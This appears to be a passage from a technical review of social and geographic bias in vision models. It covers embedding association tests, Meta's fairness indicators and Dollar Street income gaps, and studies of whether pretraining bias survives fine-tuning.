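Sirotkin and colleagues counted associations without recording their direction. In *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers*, Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt (2023) reported both size and direction for six models that use the newer transformer architecture. Their effect size, d, is positive when an association runs in the stereotyped direction. Three of the models (DINO, MoCo and MSN) learn by matching views of the same picture, while BEiT, iGPT and MAE learn by predicting parts of a picture.

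| Association tested | DINO | MoCo | MSN | BEiT | iGPT | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with career, women with family | 0.38 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Other people pleasant, Arab-Muslims unpleasant | 1.20 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Thin people pleasant, fat people unpleasant | 1.24 | 0.64 | 1.64 | 1.72 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Light skin pleasant, dark skin unpleasant | −0.13 | −0.11 | −1.09 | 1.14 | 1.31 | 0.96 |
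| White people with tools, Black people with modern weapons | −0.77 | 0.14 | −0.08 | 0.56 | 0.89 | −1.31 |
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | −0.12 | 1.68 | 0.10 | −1.02 | −0.55 | −1.15 |

Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that models can have opposite biases despite training on the same data. They list the full ImageNet-21k collection as the training set for every model except MoCo, which used the 1,000-category subset. However, Steed and Caliskan describe iGPT as trained on the subset, and Englert and Dubbelman's figure for MAE matches the subset's size. Comparing iGPT with MAE is safest because, under either account, they appear to have shared a training set. On the modern weapons test, all three sizes of iGPT had a positive d (0.49 to 1.02) and all three sizes of MAE had a negative one (−1.31 to −1.44). The test pictures were identical, and the agreement across sizes makes it unlikely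 that the difference was an accident of one training run.

Three of the tests in the table gave results in the stereotyped direction in all six models, and Brinkmann and colleagues take this as a sign that those biases come from the training data. The models could also agree because they were tested on the same pictures. Sirotkin and colleagues found that associations involving weight already appeared in the first layers of their models, where brightness may explain them. The gender–career result is more persuasive, but it would be useful to compare it with the result from an untrained transformer as well.

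The flower test gave the opposite of the expected result in BEiT, iGPT and MAE. Either these models don't link flowers with pleasant scenes, or the test doesn't measure what it should in their embeddings. Both possibilities make their results on social groups harder to interpret.

On average, the models that match views had fewer significant associations than those that predict parts of a picture. Their associations were also modestly weaker, with an average effect size (d) across all 15 tests, ignoring direction, of about 0.62 for DINO, MoCo and MSN and about 0.73 for the other three. Sirotkin and colleagues found that contrastive models had more associations than models trained on puzzles or clustering. The two findings are compatible because the studies compared view-matching with different alternatives.

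Larger models had weaker associations on average, but not on every test. From the smallest iGPT to the largest, the average d fell from 0.78 to 0.53, and five of the 15 tests changed direction. For MAE it fell from 0.74 to 0.63, mostly because of the weight test. As model size increased, the gender–career association rose from 0.22 to 0.44 in iGPT and stayed between 0.55 and 0.59 in MAE. Higher input resolution reduced the average d in versions of BEiT that had also been fine-tuned with labels, while the size of the patches DINO divides a picture into had no consistent effect.

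### Changing the pictures

Brinkmann and colleagues also changed the training pictures with counterfactual augmentation, which adds altered copies that contradict a stereotype. One program wrote a caption for each ImageNet picture. If the caption contained a word such as "man", they replaced it with its counterpart. Another program then located the person, and Stable Diffusion repainted that area to match the new caption. This produced 159,393 new pictures with a different person in the same setting.

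They first gave three published models one extra pass of training on the new pictures alone. The gender–career effect size (d) fell from 0.65 to 0.45 in BEiT, barely changed in MoCo (1.41 to 1.39) and rose slightly in MAE (0.59 to 0.64). BEiT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell, from 87.5% to 84.8%.

When MoCo was trained from scratch, its d was 1.25 without the new pictures and 1.04 with them, with no loss of accuracy. MAE's d rose from 0.50 to 0.55 with the new pictures, and its accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 71.2%. The published version of MoCo had a d of 1.41. Part of the gap between that and the 1.25 of the retrained version may come from training settings, but the gap is nearly as large as the improvement from the new pictures. Several runs of each kind would be needed to measure that improvement reliably.

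Even where the method works, it leaves most of the association in place. There are about an eighth as many new images as originals, and a model trained on both still sees the stereotypes in the originals. Stable Diffusion may also add new stereotypes, for example in the clothes it gives a woman in an office.

The widest comparison of image sources, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, covers 131 CLIP models, which learn from images and captions. It uses 26 tests of pleasantness, some with only pictures, some with only text and some with both. Compared with models trained on Conceptual 12M, a web collection whose makers replaced people's names with a general word, models trained on LAION data had an average effect size (d) 0.33 higher, and models trained on data that a neural network had filtered for quality had one 0.61 higher. Neither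 the type of network nor its size had a significant effect, so the benefit of size that Brinkmann and colleagues saw in iGPT may not extend to CLIP.

In that study's image-only tests, CLIP placed pictures of older people closer to pleasant pictures than it placed pictures of young people, the reverse of the usual human result and of the text-only tests. People had rated the pleasant and unpleasant pictures, so the reversal doesn't come from an arbitrary choice of scenes, though brightness or background could still contribute.

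The evidence suggests that an image source supplies the patterns a model can learn, such as men in offices and women at home, while the training method affects which of them end up in the embeddings and how strongly. So a method that scores low on association tests after training on ImageNet may not after training on Instagram pictures. The link between data and associations appears clearest for image-caption models, based on the counts of men and women in LAION-400M. Nobody has yet run these tests on image-only models that differ only in image source.

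### Newer models

Recent work has improved the statistics, but mainly on models that also process text. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* gives each score a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the data. It also swaps the gender labels on the faces to estimate how large the score would be if gender made no difference.

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* compares the associations inside four models with the answers they produce. Across 15 occupations and more than 800 pictures in which the worker's gender was unclear, the models often had a female association internally but answered "male". An association test on the internal features would have missed the bias in the answers, or even suggested a bias in the opposite direction. For image-only backbones, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020),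 a study of word embeddings, gives reason to doubt that association scores predict bias in later tasks.

For image-only models, the published results appear to end with the first DINO, leaving none for DINOv2 or DINOv3, which were trained on far larger and differently selected collections. The DINO results are a poor guide to the newer models. Reducing DINO's patches from 16 to 8 pixels changed the modern weapons d from −0.77 to 0.41, and a new collection and a much larger network could easily change it more. The test would be easy to run on the newer models because Steed and Caliskan have put their code and test pictures online as *Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT)*.

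## Tests for unequal accuracy across people and places

Association tests measure which ideas a model's embeddings place near which people, but not whose pictures the model gets wrong. Much of the published evidence on these errors in image-only models comes from a protocol that Meta researchers designed for any backbone, however it was trained. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022) describes three tests, called fairness indicators, built from public photo datasets.

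### How the indicators work

The gender retrieval test uses a model's frozen embeddings. It starts with about 3,000 face crops from Casual Conversations, a set of videos of paid participants in five US cities who gave their own age and gender. Annotators rated each person's skin tone on a six-step scale, which the test reduces to lighter and darker. For each face, the test finds the most similar embeddings among the 24,108 faces in the UTK Faces dataset and checks whether their gender labels match the participant's stated gender. The researchers preferred a search to a trained gender classifier, partly because fairness datasets increasingly aren't intended for training such classifiers.

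The harmful label test needs a model that can output labels, so researchers first fine-tune a self-supervised backbone on labeled ImageNet pictures. They then run it on the Casual Conversations faces and keep its five most likely labels for each face, ignoring any with a confidence below 0.1. They count "face" and "people" as correct, and "prison" and animal labels such as "ape" and "swine" as harmful. A second version of the test uses people cropped from everyday scenes in Open Images.

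The object recognition test uses Dollar Street, in a version with 16,073 images from 289 households in 54 countries. It matches the 108 kinds of object in the set to 94 ImageNet categories, and researchers again fine-tune the backbone on ImageNet pictures. A prediction is correct if the right label is among the model's top five. Pictures from one home tend to look alike, so the program averages the results within each household before averaging across households. It also sorts households by monthly income in dollars:

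income group = round(ln(income) / 3)

The income boundaries fall near $90 and $1,800 a month, giving 62 low-income, 177 medium-income and 50 high-income households. The medium group is very broad, including homes on $93 and $1,700 a month.

### The case for uncurated images

The indicators became the main evidence that uncurated images make fairer models. Meta AI's *SEER 10B* (2022), the company's announcement of its ten-billion-parameter SEER model, called it "more fair" and stressed that its training images were much more geographically diverse than ImageNet. In the SEER paper, Goyal and colleagues checked only the single most similar face in the gender retrieval test. These are the percentages of matches:

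| Model | Pretraining images | Men | Women | Gap (points) | Women with darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ImageNet | 91.8 | 67.5 | 24 | 58.2 |
| SwAV | ImageNet | 93.0 | 62.1 | 31 | 50.3 |
| SEER, 700 million parameters | One billion from Instagram | 96.1 | 86.7 | 9 | 78.2 |
| SEER, 10 billion parameters | One billion from Instagram | 95.8 | 93.9 | 2 | 90.3 |

The SwAV model and the smaller SEER model share a method and a network design, so the fall in the gap from 31 points to 9 seems to come from the images. Nearly all of the fall comes from better results for women. About 48% of the faces in UTK Faces are labeled female, so a random face would match a woman's gender 48% of the time. SwAV's 50.3% for women with darker skin was barely better. Its high score for men may partly reflect a tendency to return men's faces for everyone.

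The largest model had a two-point gap overall but a larger gap among women. It failed to match 9.7% of women with darker skin, compared with 3.2% of women with lighter skin.

The other two tests also favored SEER over the supervised ImageNet model. The supervised model labeled 6.0% of lighter-skinned women as animals, while the largest SEER model did so for at most 0.2% of any gender and skin-tone group. On Dollar Street, the largest SEER model was 11.4 points more accurate than the supervised one in low-income homes and 8.7 points in high-income homes. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the Instagram images were more diverse and that a large network could learn more from them.

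### Image source or number of images?

The SEER comparison changes both the source and the number of training images, since a billion Instagram images are almost 800 times as many as ImageNet's 1.28 million. In the indicators paper, Goyal and colleagues separated the two by also training SEER models on one million and 32 million Instagram images.

With a million Instagram images, gender retrieval was about as accurate as with ImageNet, and Dollar Street accuracy seemed slightly lower. Retrieval improved greatly at 32 million images and then changed little up to a billion, whereas Dollar Street accuracy rose most between 32 million and a billion. Both improvements therefore depended on having far more images. They may also depend on the source of the images, but testing that would require comparing Instagram with another source of about a billion images.

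Even the size-matched comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because SwAV's settings had been tuned for ImageNet and SEER's for random internet images. Each setup was also trained only once, so it's unclear how much the results vary by chance. The starting gap between men and women also depends on the scoring. When the researchers counted the 10 or 50 most similar faces instead of one, the gap was about 20 points for SwAV and 25 for the supervised model, the reverse of their order in the SEER paper.

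Results for another model in the indicators paper give some support to training on uncurated images. The model was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images whose hashtags matched English nouns, with the hashtags as labels. It was less accurate than SEER on Dollar Street in every income group and region, and had a larger gender retrieval gap, even though it was trained on more than three times as many images. The word filter, the use of labels, or both could explain the difference.

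The harmful label test gives the weakest support for pretraining on Instagram images. SwAV trained on ImageNet gave animal labels to at most 0.3% of any group by gender and skin tone, while the smaller SEER model gave them to up to 0.7%. Most of the improvement over the supervised model therefore seems to come from training without labels. The results were worse for Instagram on people cropped from Open Images, where models pretrained on its images were among the most likely to give harmful labels, mostly animal ones, and SwAV trained on ImageNet was the least likely.

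Some of these percentages are also based on very few faces. The test uses only 62 faces of people aged 70 or over from Casual Conversations, so the largest SEER model's 1.6% rate of "prison" labels in that age group corresponds to one face.

Both label-based tests also depend on ImageNet through fine-tuning. A SEER model may have been pretrained on Instagram photos of many kinds of stove, but it learns which pictures to label "stove" from ImageNet. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that this can introduce bias, though they argue that models can still be compared if all go through the same procedure. That is reasonable for ranking models, but the remaining gap on Dollar Street can't be attributed to the pretraining images alone.

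Network size mattered on some tests. When trained on a billion Instagram images, the 700-million-parameter network was about 15 points better than a small ResNet-50 at retrieving women with darker skin. When trained on only a million images, the larger network had no such advantage. This fits the conjecture that small networks can't make full use of a varied collection. But increasing SEER from 700 million to ten billion parameters barely changed its accuracy on Dollar Street, from 59.5% to 59.7% in low-income homes and from 66.0% to 65.9% in Africa.

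### What good gender retrieval measures

A small gap in gender retrieval doesn't prove that a model is fair. A model whose embeddings held no information about gender would return men and women in nearly equal numbers and match about half of the faces in each group by chance, so its gap would be close to zero, as SEER's is. Whether the missing information would be a fault depends on the use. Someone searching for other pictures of a woman would want the results to show women, but an employer sorting job applications would do better with embeddings that don't reveal gender.

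The labels are also contested. The test has only two genders because UTK Faces has no others. The UTK Faces labels record how people looked to an annotator, so a mismatch can mean that the model confused two people or that the annotator guessed wrong. Casual Conversations uses people's own answers, but few participants chose anything other than male or female. All the query faces come from five US cities, so the test can't show whether a model represents people in Lagos or Jakarta equally well.

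Meta later tested DINOv2 on these faces with a frozen backbone and found only two harmful labels, both for pictures with prison-like bars in the background. The protocol has probably reached its limit as a check on harmful labels for these faces, because a score this close to zero can't show whether a newer model is safer. The remaining comparison between Meta's successive models is therefore on Dollar Street.

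### Measuring the gap between rich and poor homes

Meta has published Dollar Street results for SEER, DINOv2 and DINOv3 using the same protocol. The table gives accuracy in percent and two measures of inequality. The gap is high-income accuracy minus low-income accuracy. The error ratio is the low-income error rate divided by the high-income error rate. For DINOv3, the ratio is (100 − 69.6) / (100 − 90.9), or about 3.3.

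| Model | Low income | High income | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet | 48.3 | 77.9 | 29.6 | 2.3 |
| SEER, 10 billion parameters | 59.7 | 86.6 | 26.9 | 3.0 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 90.5 | 23.1 | 3.4 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 90.9 | 21.3 | 3.3 |

Whether poorer homes are catching up depends on the measure. The gap in error rates between low-income and high-income homes shrinks with each model, but the ratio of the two rates rises from 2.3 to 3.3. Between the supervised model and DINOv3, the error rate fell from 51.7% to 30.4% in low-income homes and from 22.1% to 9.1% in high-income homes. The drop was larger in percentage points for low-income homes, but it removed about two-fifths of their errors, compared with about three-fifths for high-income homes.

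High-income homes also had less room to improve. If two groups have error rates of 40% and 20% and both rates halve, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10 while the ratio stays at 2. A gap can therefore shrink because accuracy improved for both groups.

Meta's claim that SEER improved most for poorer homes also depends on the measure used. Goyal and colleagues divided the gain in accuracy by the supervised model's accuracy and got 24% for low-income homes and 11% for high-income ones. Dividing the same gains by the supervised model's error rate gives 22% and 39%, so by that measure richer homes improved most.

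For the charity with an app that names household objects, accuracy in low-income homes may be a more useful figure than either the gap or the error ratio. It rose by more than 21 points. The gap shows how many extra mistakes the app's poorer users would see, about 21 per hundred pictures with DINOv3. The error ratio is more useful for checking whether improvements reach everyone at the same pace.

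The table can't show what caused the progress, because the models differ in size, method and training images. Still, DINOv2, trained on 142 million selected images, beat the largest SEER model, trained on a billion uncurated ones, in every income group and region. Good results for poorer homes therefore don't require an uncurated collection.

### When better models widen the gap

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, found that the gap widened, whereas it shrinks in Meta's table. They tested 98 models, including DINOv2 and image-caption models such as CLIP. As ImageNet accuracy rose, Dollar Street accuracy rose almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa, and the gap between the two regions more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. The gap averaged 14.5 points for ResNets and was 17.0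 points for the best CLIP model.

Part of the conflict may come from differences in how hard the tests are. Richards and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model's most likely label was right, while Meta's protocol accepts a correct label anywhere in the top five. In an invented example, the odds of a correct answer (correct answers per wrong one) are always four times as high for richer homes. When accuracy is 5% in poorer homes, it is 17% in richer homes, a gap of 12 points. At 33% and 67%, the gap is 34 points, and at 80% and 94%, it is 14. So the gap can first widen and then narrow as models improve, even if the fourfold difference in odds never changes.

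Meta's figures roughly fit this pattern. The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high in high-income homes for the supervised model and 4.4 times as high for both SEER and DINOv3. The two sets of results would be compatible if Richards and colleagues' models were still at the stage where the gap widens.

The size of the gap also depends on the test images. On GeoDE, Richards and colleagues found smaller gaps, 5.0 points for ResNets and 6.5 for the best CLIP model, and progress on ImageNet didn't predict whether the gap would shrink or grow.

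Average accuracy can also hide such gaps when developers choose between models. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) introduces a score that predicts how well a classifier will handle unfamiliar pictures. The score compares the model's outputs for pairs of ImageNet pictures from the same category with those for pairs from different categories. Across 27 ImageNet models, it had a rank correlation of at least 0.905 with accuracy on Dollar Street. A correlation with overall accuracy doesn't show how accurate a model is on pictures from poorer homes, so developers who use such a score would still need to compare accuracy across income groups. The evidence for self-supervised backbones is also limited, because the study excluded several whose classifier layers didn't work and used only 1,600 Dollar Street images.

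### Why Europe scores highest

Meta left EU images out of SEER's pretraining data, yet SEER was most accurate on Dollar Street images from Europe. The largest model scored 85.6% on them, compared with 81.1% for the Americas, 76.3% for Asia and 65.9% for Africa. This suggests that a model's accuracy on a region doesn't depend mainly on having training images from there.

Dollar Street's mix of households probably explains much of this. The set has no low-income homes in Europe, where 17 of the 34 households are medium-income and 17 high-income. In Africa, 37 of the 63 are low-income and only three are high-income. Suppose that accuracy depended only on the income group. SEER's scores for the three groups (59.7%, 78.5% and 86.6%) would then give these regional scores:

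Europe: (17 × 78.5 + 17 × 86.6) / 34 = 82.6

Africa: (37 × 59.7 + 23 × 78.5 + 3 × 86.6) / 63 = 67.8

The expected difference is about 15 points and the actual difference is about 20, so income could account for roughly three-quarters of the gap between the regions. This doesn't prove that income is the cause, because more than half of the low-income homes are African, and the low-income score may reflect something about Africa other than income. Comparing African and European homes with the same income would settle the question, but the dataset has no low-income European homes and very few high-income African ones.

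Wealthy homes in Europe may also look enough like wealthy homes elsewhere for a model to learn about them from American pictures. Some European countries are outside the EU, and fine-tuning added ImageNet pictures, which lean toward the United States and Europe.

### What Dollar Street counts as an error

A low score in poorer homes may partly reflect labels that don't match the picture. When Gustafson and colleagues had annotators check the Dollar Street images that matched ImageNet categories, they disputed 2,476 labels, or 18.1%. The researchers then showed the disputed images to people from six countries. Annotators from the region where a picture was taken rejected its label 49.1% of the time, and those from elsewhere 46.8%, so the disputes don't seem to come from outsiders misunderstanding local objects. Disagreement was highest for toilet paper (88.4%) and refrigerators (83.5%).

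*Bridging the Digital Divide* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) shows that one label can cover very different objects. In some homes, the picture labeled "toilet paper" shows grass, leaves, newspaper or water. The researchers had CLIP, an image-caption model, rank all the images by their similarity to each label. It found 86.5% of the toilet-paper pictures from the richest quarter of the images and 7.3% of those from the poorest quarter. Under these labels, a model is marked wrong if it answers "grass" for toilet paper or "pot" for a refrigerator made of cooling pots. The researchers note that objects vary more in poorer homes, probably because people improvise and the goods are less standardized.

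If disputed labels are more common in poorer homes, both the gap and the error ratio could overstate how much worse a model sees those homes. But removing the disputed pictures would also remove many of the improvised objects that make the test useful. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) instead describes each object by its purpose. It used GPT-4o to write descriptions for 270 Dollar Street topics and asked 21 people in seven countries to check them. With these labels, the cooling pots could count as a refrigerator if the model recognized their purpose, though an image-only backbone would first have to learn that purpose from labeled examples.

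Newer versions of Dollar Street are larger, with 38,479 images from 63 countries, but coverage is still uneven. Nwatu and colleagues count 4,704 images from India and 45 from Canada. Household incomes are also estimates, based on what households report earning and consuming, adjusted for family size and local prices. These problems matter less when comparing two models on the same images than when estimating how a model will perform in a country.

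### Why models make more errors in poorer homes

Gustafson and colleagues looked for visual causes of the errors. For each kind of object, they chose three typical pictures, usually the ones a ResNet-50 model recognized most confidently. Annotators then marked how each of about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures differed from the typical ones, choosing from 16 factors such as pose, texture, lighting and background. They marked 3.2 factors per picture on average.

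The researchers then measured how much more common each factor was among a model's errors than among all pictures:

excess = (share of errors with the factor − share of all pictures with it) / share of all pictures with it

An excess of 1 means the factor was twice as common among the errors. For CLIP, the excess was 0.88 for unusual texture, 0.76 for partly hidden objects and 0.73 for objects that looked smaller than usual. Unusual texture had the strongest link to errors in low-income homes. Annotators marked it in 10.2% of pictures from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes, a much larger difference than for most factors.

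Background, pose and pattern were among the most frequently marked factors, but background wasn't among those most strongly linked to errors overall. Unusual backgrounds were still more than twice as common among CLIP's errors on African bathrooms and showers as among all pictures of them. For African sofas, the main factor was texture, with an excess of 7.2. A developer who wants to fix errors on one kind of object would therefore need to check that object separately.

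Accuracy gaps are larger for objects that look more different across incomes. Gustafson and colleagues compared the mix of factors between each pair of income groups. The quarter of object types that differed most, which included roofs and ceilings, had about three times the accuracy loss of the quarter that differed least, which included pens and phones. This suggests that collecting more pictures from poor homes could help for roofs but would do little good for pens.

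Texture, hidden objects and unusual shape were consistently among the factors most linked to errors for convolutional networks, transformers and SEER. Neither self-supervised training nor a billion Instagram images removed the problem. However, all the models except CLIP were pretrained or fine-tuned on the large version of ImageNet, which may have made them more alike.

These links don't prove that texture causes the errors. The typical pictures were mostly ones that an ImageNet-trained model found easy, so "unusual" partly means "unlike what such a model recognizes". Texture also can't explain most of the errors in low-income homes, because few of the pictures there were marked for texture, even though the mark was more common among the errors.

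One small experiment supports a causal role for texture. Gustafson and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained to rely less on texture. Both models learned from labeled ImageNet pictures. The second model was more accurate on low-income pictures marked for texture (29.3% versus 25.2%), African pictures marked for texture (21.6% versus 18.6%), and all pictures (33.0% versus 32.2%). Changing how a model uses texture can therefore help without new images from poorer homes, but the second model still missed about seven in ten of the low-income pictures marked for texture.

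## Whether pretraining bias reaches the final task

Bias in a backbone harms people only if it affects the finished product's decisions. Suppose a web collection shows most stoves with a woman nearby and most space heaters without one. Pretraining may record this link in the embeddings, depending partly on the training method. The charity with the household-object app then adapts the backbone with its own labeled photographs. If women in those photographs also appear mainly beside stoves, the link helps the classifier, and fine-tuning may strengthen it. Fine-tuning may instead weaken the link if women appear equally often beside heaters, since it then doesn't help.

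In the last step, the app announces "stove" if the classifier's score for a picture passes a threshold, say 0.5. If a woman's presence raises a heater's score from 0.4 to 0.6, the app gives the wrong answer, but a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 doesn't change the answer.

Researchers disagree mainly about how fine-tuning affects the bias of a pretrained backbone. Some find that the final model can inherit this bias even when the fine-tuning data are balanced. Others find that the final model's bias depends mostly on the fine-tuning data, so a developer can overwrite the backbone's bias with modest effort.

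### Biases that survive adaptation

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a linear classifier to explain how a bias can survive. Such a classifier multiplies each feature x of a picture by a weight w, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability with a function σ. Fine-tuning changes the weights after each labeled picture i:

w ← w − η (σ(w · xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ

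Here yᵢ is 1 for a stove and 0 for a heater, and η sets the size of the step. Each step changes the weights by a multiple of xᵢ, the features of picture i. Suppose one feature is 1 when a woman is present and 0 otherwise. If no fine-tuning picture contains a woman, that feature is always 0 and its weight never changes. To use invented numbers, if pretraining left that weight at 2, adding a woman to a picture of a heater would raise its total from −1 to 1, and the probability of "stove" from 27% to 73%.

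Developers usually discard the pretrained model's final classifier, including that weight, and train a new one. But the backbone can have a similar problem. If a woman's presence in a picture moves its embedding toward those of stoves, a new classifier that uses the embeddings to detect stoves will also respond to women.

To test whether pretraining bias carries over to later tasks, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, trained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset with labels, and fine-tuned it on several other tasks. They then measured how often adding the square to a correctly classified picture made the fine-tuned model misclassify it. In a second version, they also added squares evenly across the categories of the fine-tuning pictures, so that the square did not predict a picture's category.

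| Fine-tuning pictures | Backbone frozen | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| No yellow squares | Bias remains | Bias remains but is weaker |
| Squares spread evenly over the categories | Bias partly remains | Fine-tuning removes the bias |

Adding more squares during pretraining made the original model more sensitive to them but had no clear effect on the adapted models. A rare pattern in pretraining can therefore still matter after adaptation.

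The same happened with natural features. Salman and colleagues selected COCO pictures in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did, and trained a model to tell dogs from cats. After they adapted it to pictures without people, the presence of people still affected its answers, even when they had trained all the layers. From CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, they selected pictures in which men were mostly old and women mostly young, and trained another model on them. A classifier trained on that model's frozen backbone still tended to call men old, even though the classifier's training data had equal numbers of men and women, balanced by age.

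In both experiments, the researchers exaggerated the bias through their choice of pictures. They also found inherited biases after ordinary ImageNet pretraining. ImageNet models associate round yellow shapes with tennis balls, a category that CIFAR-10 doesn't have. Pasting such a shape onto CIFAR-10 pictures skewed the predictions of models pretrained on ImageNet but not those of models trained only on CIFAR-10. All of these models learned from labels, so the results are indirect evidence about self-supervised ones.

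### Biases that fine-tuning data overwrite

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They made a deliberately biased backbone by training a ResNet-50 to tell men from women in CelebA, and compared it with three backbones trained on other attributes, such as wearing a hat. They then finetuned all the layers of each backbone on 1,024 images to detect one of 11 further attributes. They measured bias as the gap between women and men in the false positive rate, the share of faces without the attribute that the classifier labels as having it.

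For seven of the 11 attributes, the gender-trained backbone led to no more bias than the others. It led to more for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. The fine-tuned model was more likely to inherit bias when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, and when gender was easier to see than the attribute. With more labeled pictures, the choice of backbone stopped affecting the gap, at about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags. A charity with a few thousand photographs might therefore avoid inheriting some biases but not others.

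Wang and Russakovsky next changed the fine-tuning images. In the eye-bag task, women made up 20% of the faces with eye bags. The table shows results for a backbone pretrained on ImageNet with MoCo, a self-supervised method. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random face with eye bags above a random face without them, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Women's share of fine-tuning faces with eye bags | AUC | Extra false positives for men (points) |
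|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 |

Collecting different pictures worked better than giving more weight to existing ones. Reweighting reduced the gap from 45 points to 34 at an effective share of 30%, and to 17 at 40%.

These figures show how strongly the fine-tuning data affect the gap, but not how much of it came from the backbone. The fine-tuning faces were themselves skewed toward men, so even a model that started from an unbiased backbone could have learned the link from them.

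The researchers tested under-representation separately. They fine-tuned a model pretrained on ImageNet with 128 pictures of 15 kinds of object, 90% from COCO and 10% from Dollar Street, and it recognized 8.4% of Dollar Street objects. A model pretrained on GeoDE, which is more geographically varied than ImageNet, reached 13.1% with the same fine-tuning pictures. When Dollar Street's share of the pictures rose to 20%, the ImageNet model reached 21.7%. About 13 extra Dollar Street pictures therefore improved recognition more than changing the pretraining collection did.

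The result is striking, but all three scores are very low, even though the correct label only had to be among the top five predictions. It is also unclear how well the GeoDE model would have done with 20%. Combining better pretraining with better fine-tuning data might help more than either does alone.

### Why the results differ

Wang and Russakovsky attribute the disagreement mainly to frozen layers. The yellow-square experiment shows that freezing matters, and freezing is common because developers design backbones such as DINOv3 to work without fine-tuning.

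But freezing can't explain why the dog-and-cat model still responded to people after all its layers had been trained. The reason is probably that the pictures of dogs and cats contained no people, so nothing in them contradicted the link between dogs and people. Wang and Russakovsky's fine-tuning faces included both men and women, so training could correct a false link between gender and eye bags. The charity would face the same problem as the dog-and-cat model if it photographed its stoves and heaters in empty rooms, though that might seem the careful thing to do.

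The two positions are therefore compatible. Fine-tuning can overwrite a bias if the developer trains enough of the network on enough pictures and those pictures contradict the bias. The last condition is the hardest to meet because a developer can deliberately balance only the features somebody has thought of.

### Whether self-supervised backbones pass on less

Bias in a backbone trained without labels might be easier to correct. In *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023) measured how similar a model's embeddings of objects, such as cars and surfboards, were to its embeddings of men and women. They ranked these similarities before and after fine-tuning and correlated the two rankings. Models trained with labels on the large version of ImageNet were more likely to keep their original associations than the self-supervised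 models MoCo and SimCLR.

The self-supervised models trained on the much smaller 1,000-category subset, so the difference may come from the amount of data as well as the labels. A low correlation also means only that the associations changed, not necessarily that they improved. Ranjit and colleagues found that fine-tuning on larger collections was more likely to introduce new gender associations.

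Two other studies measured results on the final task. *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness*, by Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues, compared more than 100 models on three collections of health and behavior data. In the most favorable cases, with certain ways of fine-tuning, self-supervised pretraining improved fairness measures by 30% with about a 2% loss in performance. The experiment supports the general idea that labels can introduce bias, but it used sensor readings and other time series and did not test web images.

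In *Does the Fairness of Your Pre-Training Hold Up?*, Seth and Pai pretrained networks with six self-supervised methods on two collections of skin images, ISIC-2019 and Fitzpatrick17k, and compared them with networks trained only with labels. One of their fairness measures was the lowest rate of positive predictions for any skin type divided by the highest, where 1 means equal rates. Methods that compare views raised the average AUC by 0.065 and the ratio by 0.065 (with a spread of 0.105). Masked prediction raised the AUC by 0.037 and the ratio by 0.104 (with a spread of 0.089). The gains in AUC were fairly consistent, but the gains in the fairness ratio were about the same size as their spread.

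Seth and Pai conclude that the mix of skin tones in the pretraining set matters most. Their averages only weakly support this, because swapping one skin collection for the other changed the ratio by at most 0.043, and not always in favor of the more varied collection. Equal rates of positive predictions are also a doubtful goal for diagnosis, because an accurate model should report a disease more often in a patient group where it is more common.

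### Bias transfer in image-caption models

Image-caption models are a useful extreme case because developers can use them without any fine-tuning. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) tested whether associations in the embeddings also show up in search results. In one experiment, they measured whether each picture of a Black woman was closer in the embeddings to 25 very positive words or 25 very negative ones. They then had the model retrieve the 500 sentences that best matched the picture and averaged how positive the words in those sentences were.

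Across 114 such analyses with three models, the average rank correlation between the two measures was 0.83. A high correlation is expected because both measures depend on the same similarities between embeddings, but it confirms that a plain search does not remove the bias. The correlation was stronger for larger, more accurate models.

Bias in a pretrained model may not carry over predictably when a trained component is added. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) took ten CLIP models of similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each to the same language model, kept both frozen, and trained only a small network between them to answer questions and write captions. For each of 28 combinations of measures and groups, they compared bias in the CLIP models with bias in the combined systems. The strongest correlation was 0.61, and none was statistically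 significant.

With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link. Ramos and colleagues suggest that training pulls the different models toward the same language model's embedding space. Consistent with this, the average similarity between the models' embedding spaces rose from 0.940 to 0.994. But the models could also have converged on a shared bias. If all ten CLIP models had learned the same stereotype from the web and passed it on in full, the differences between them would still show no correlation.

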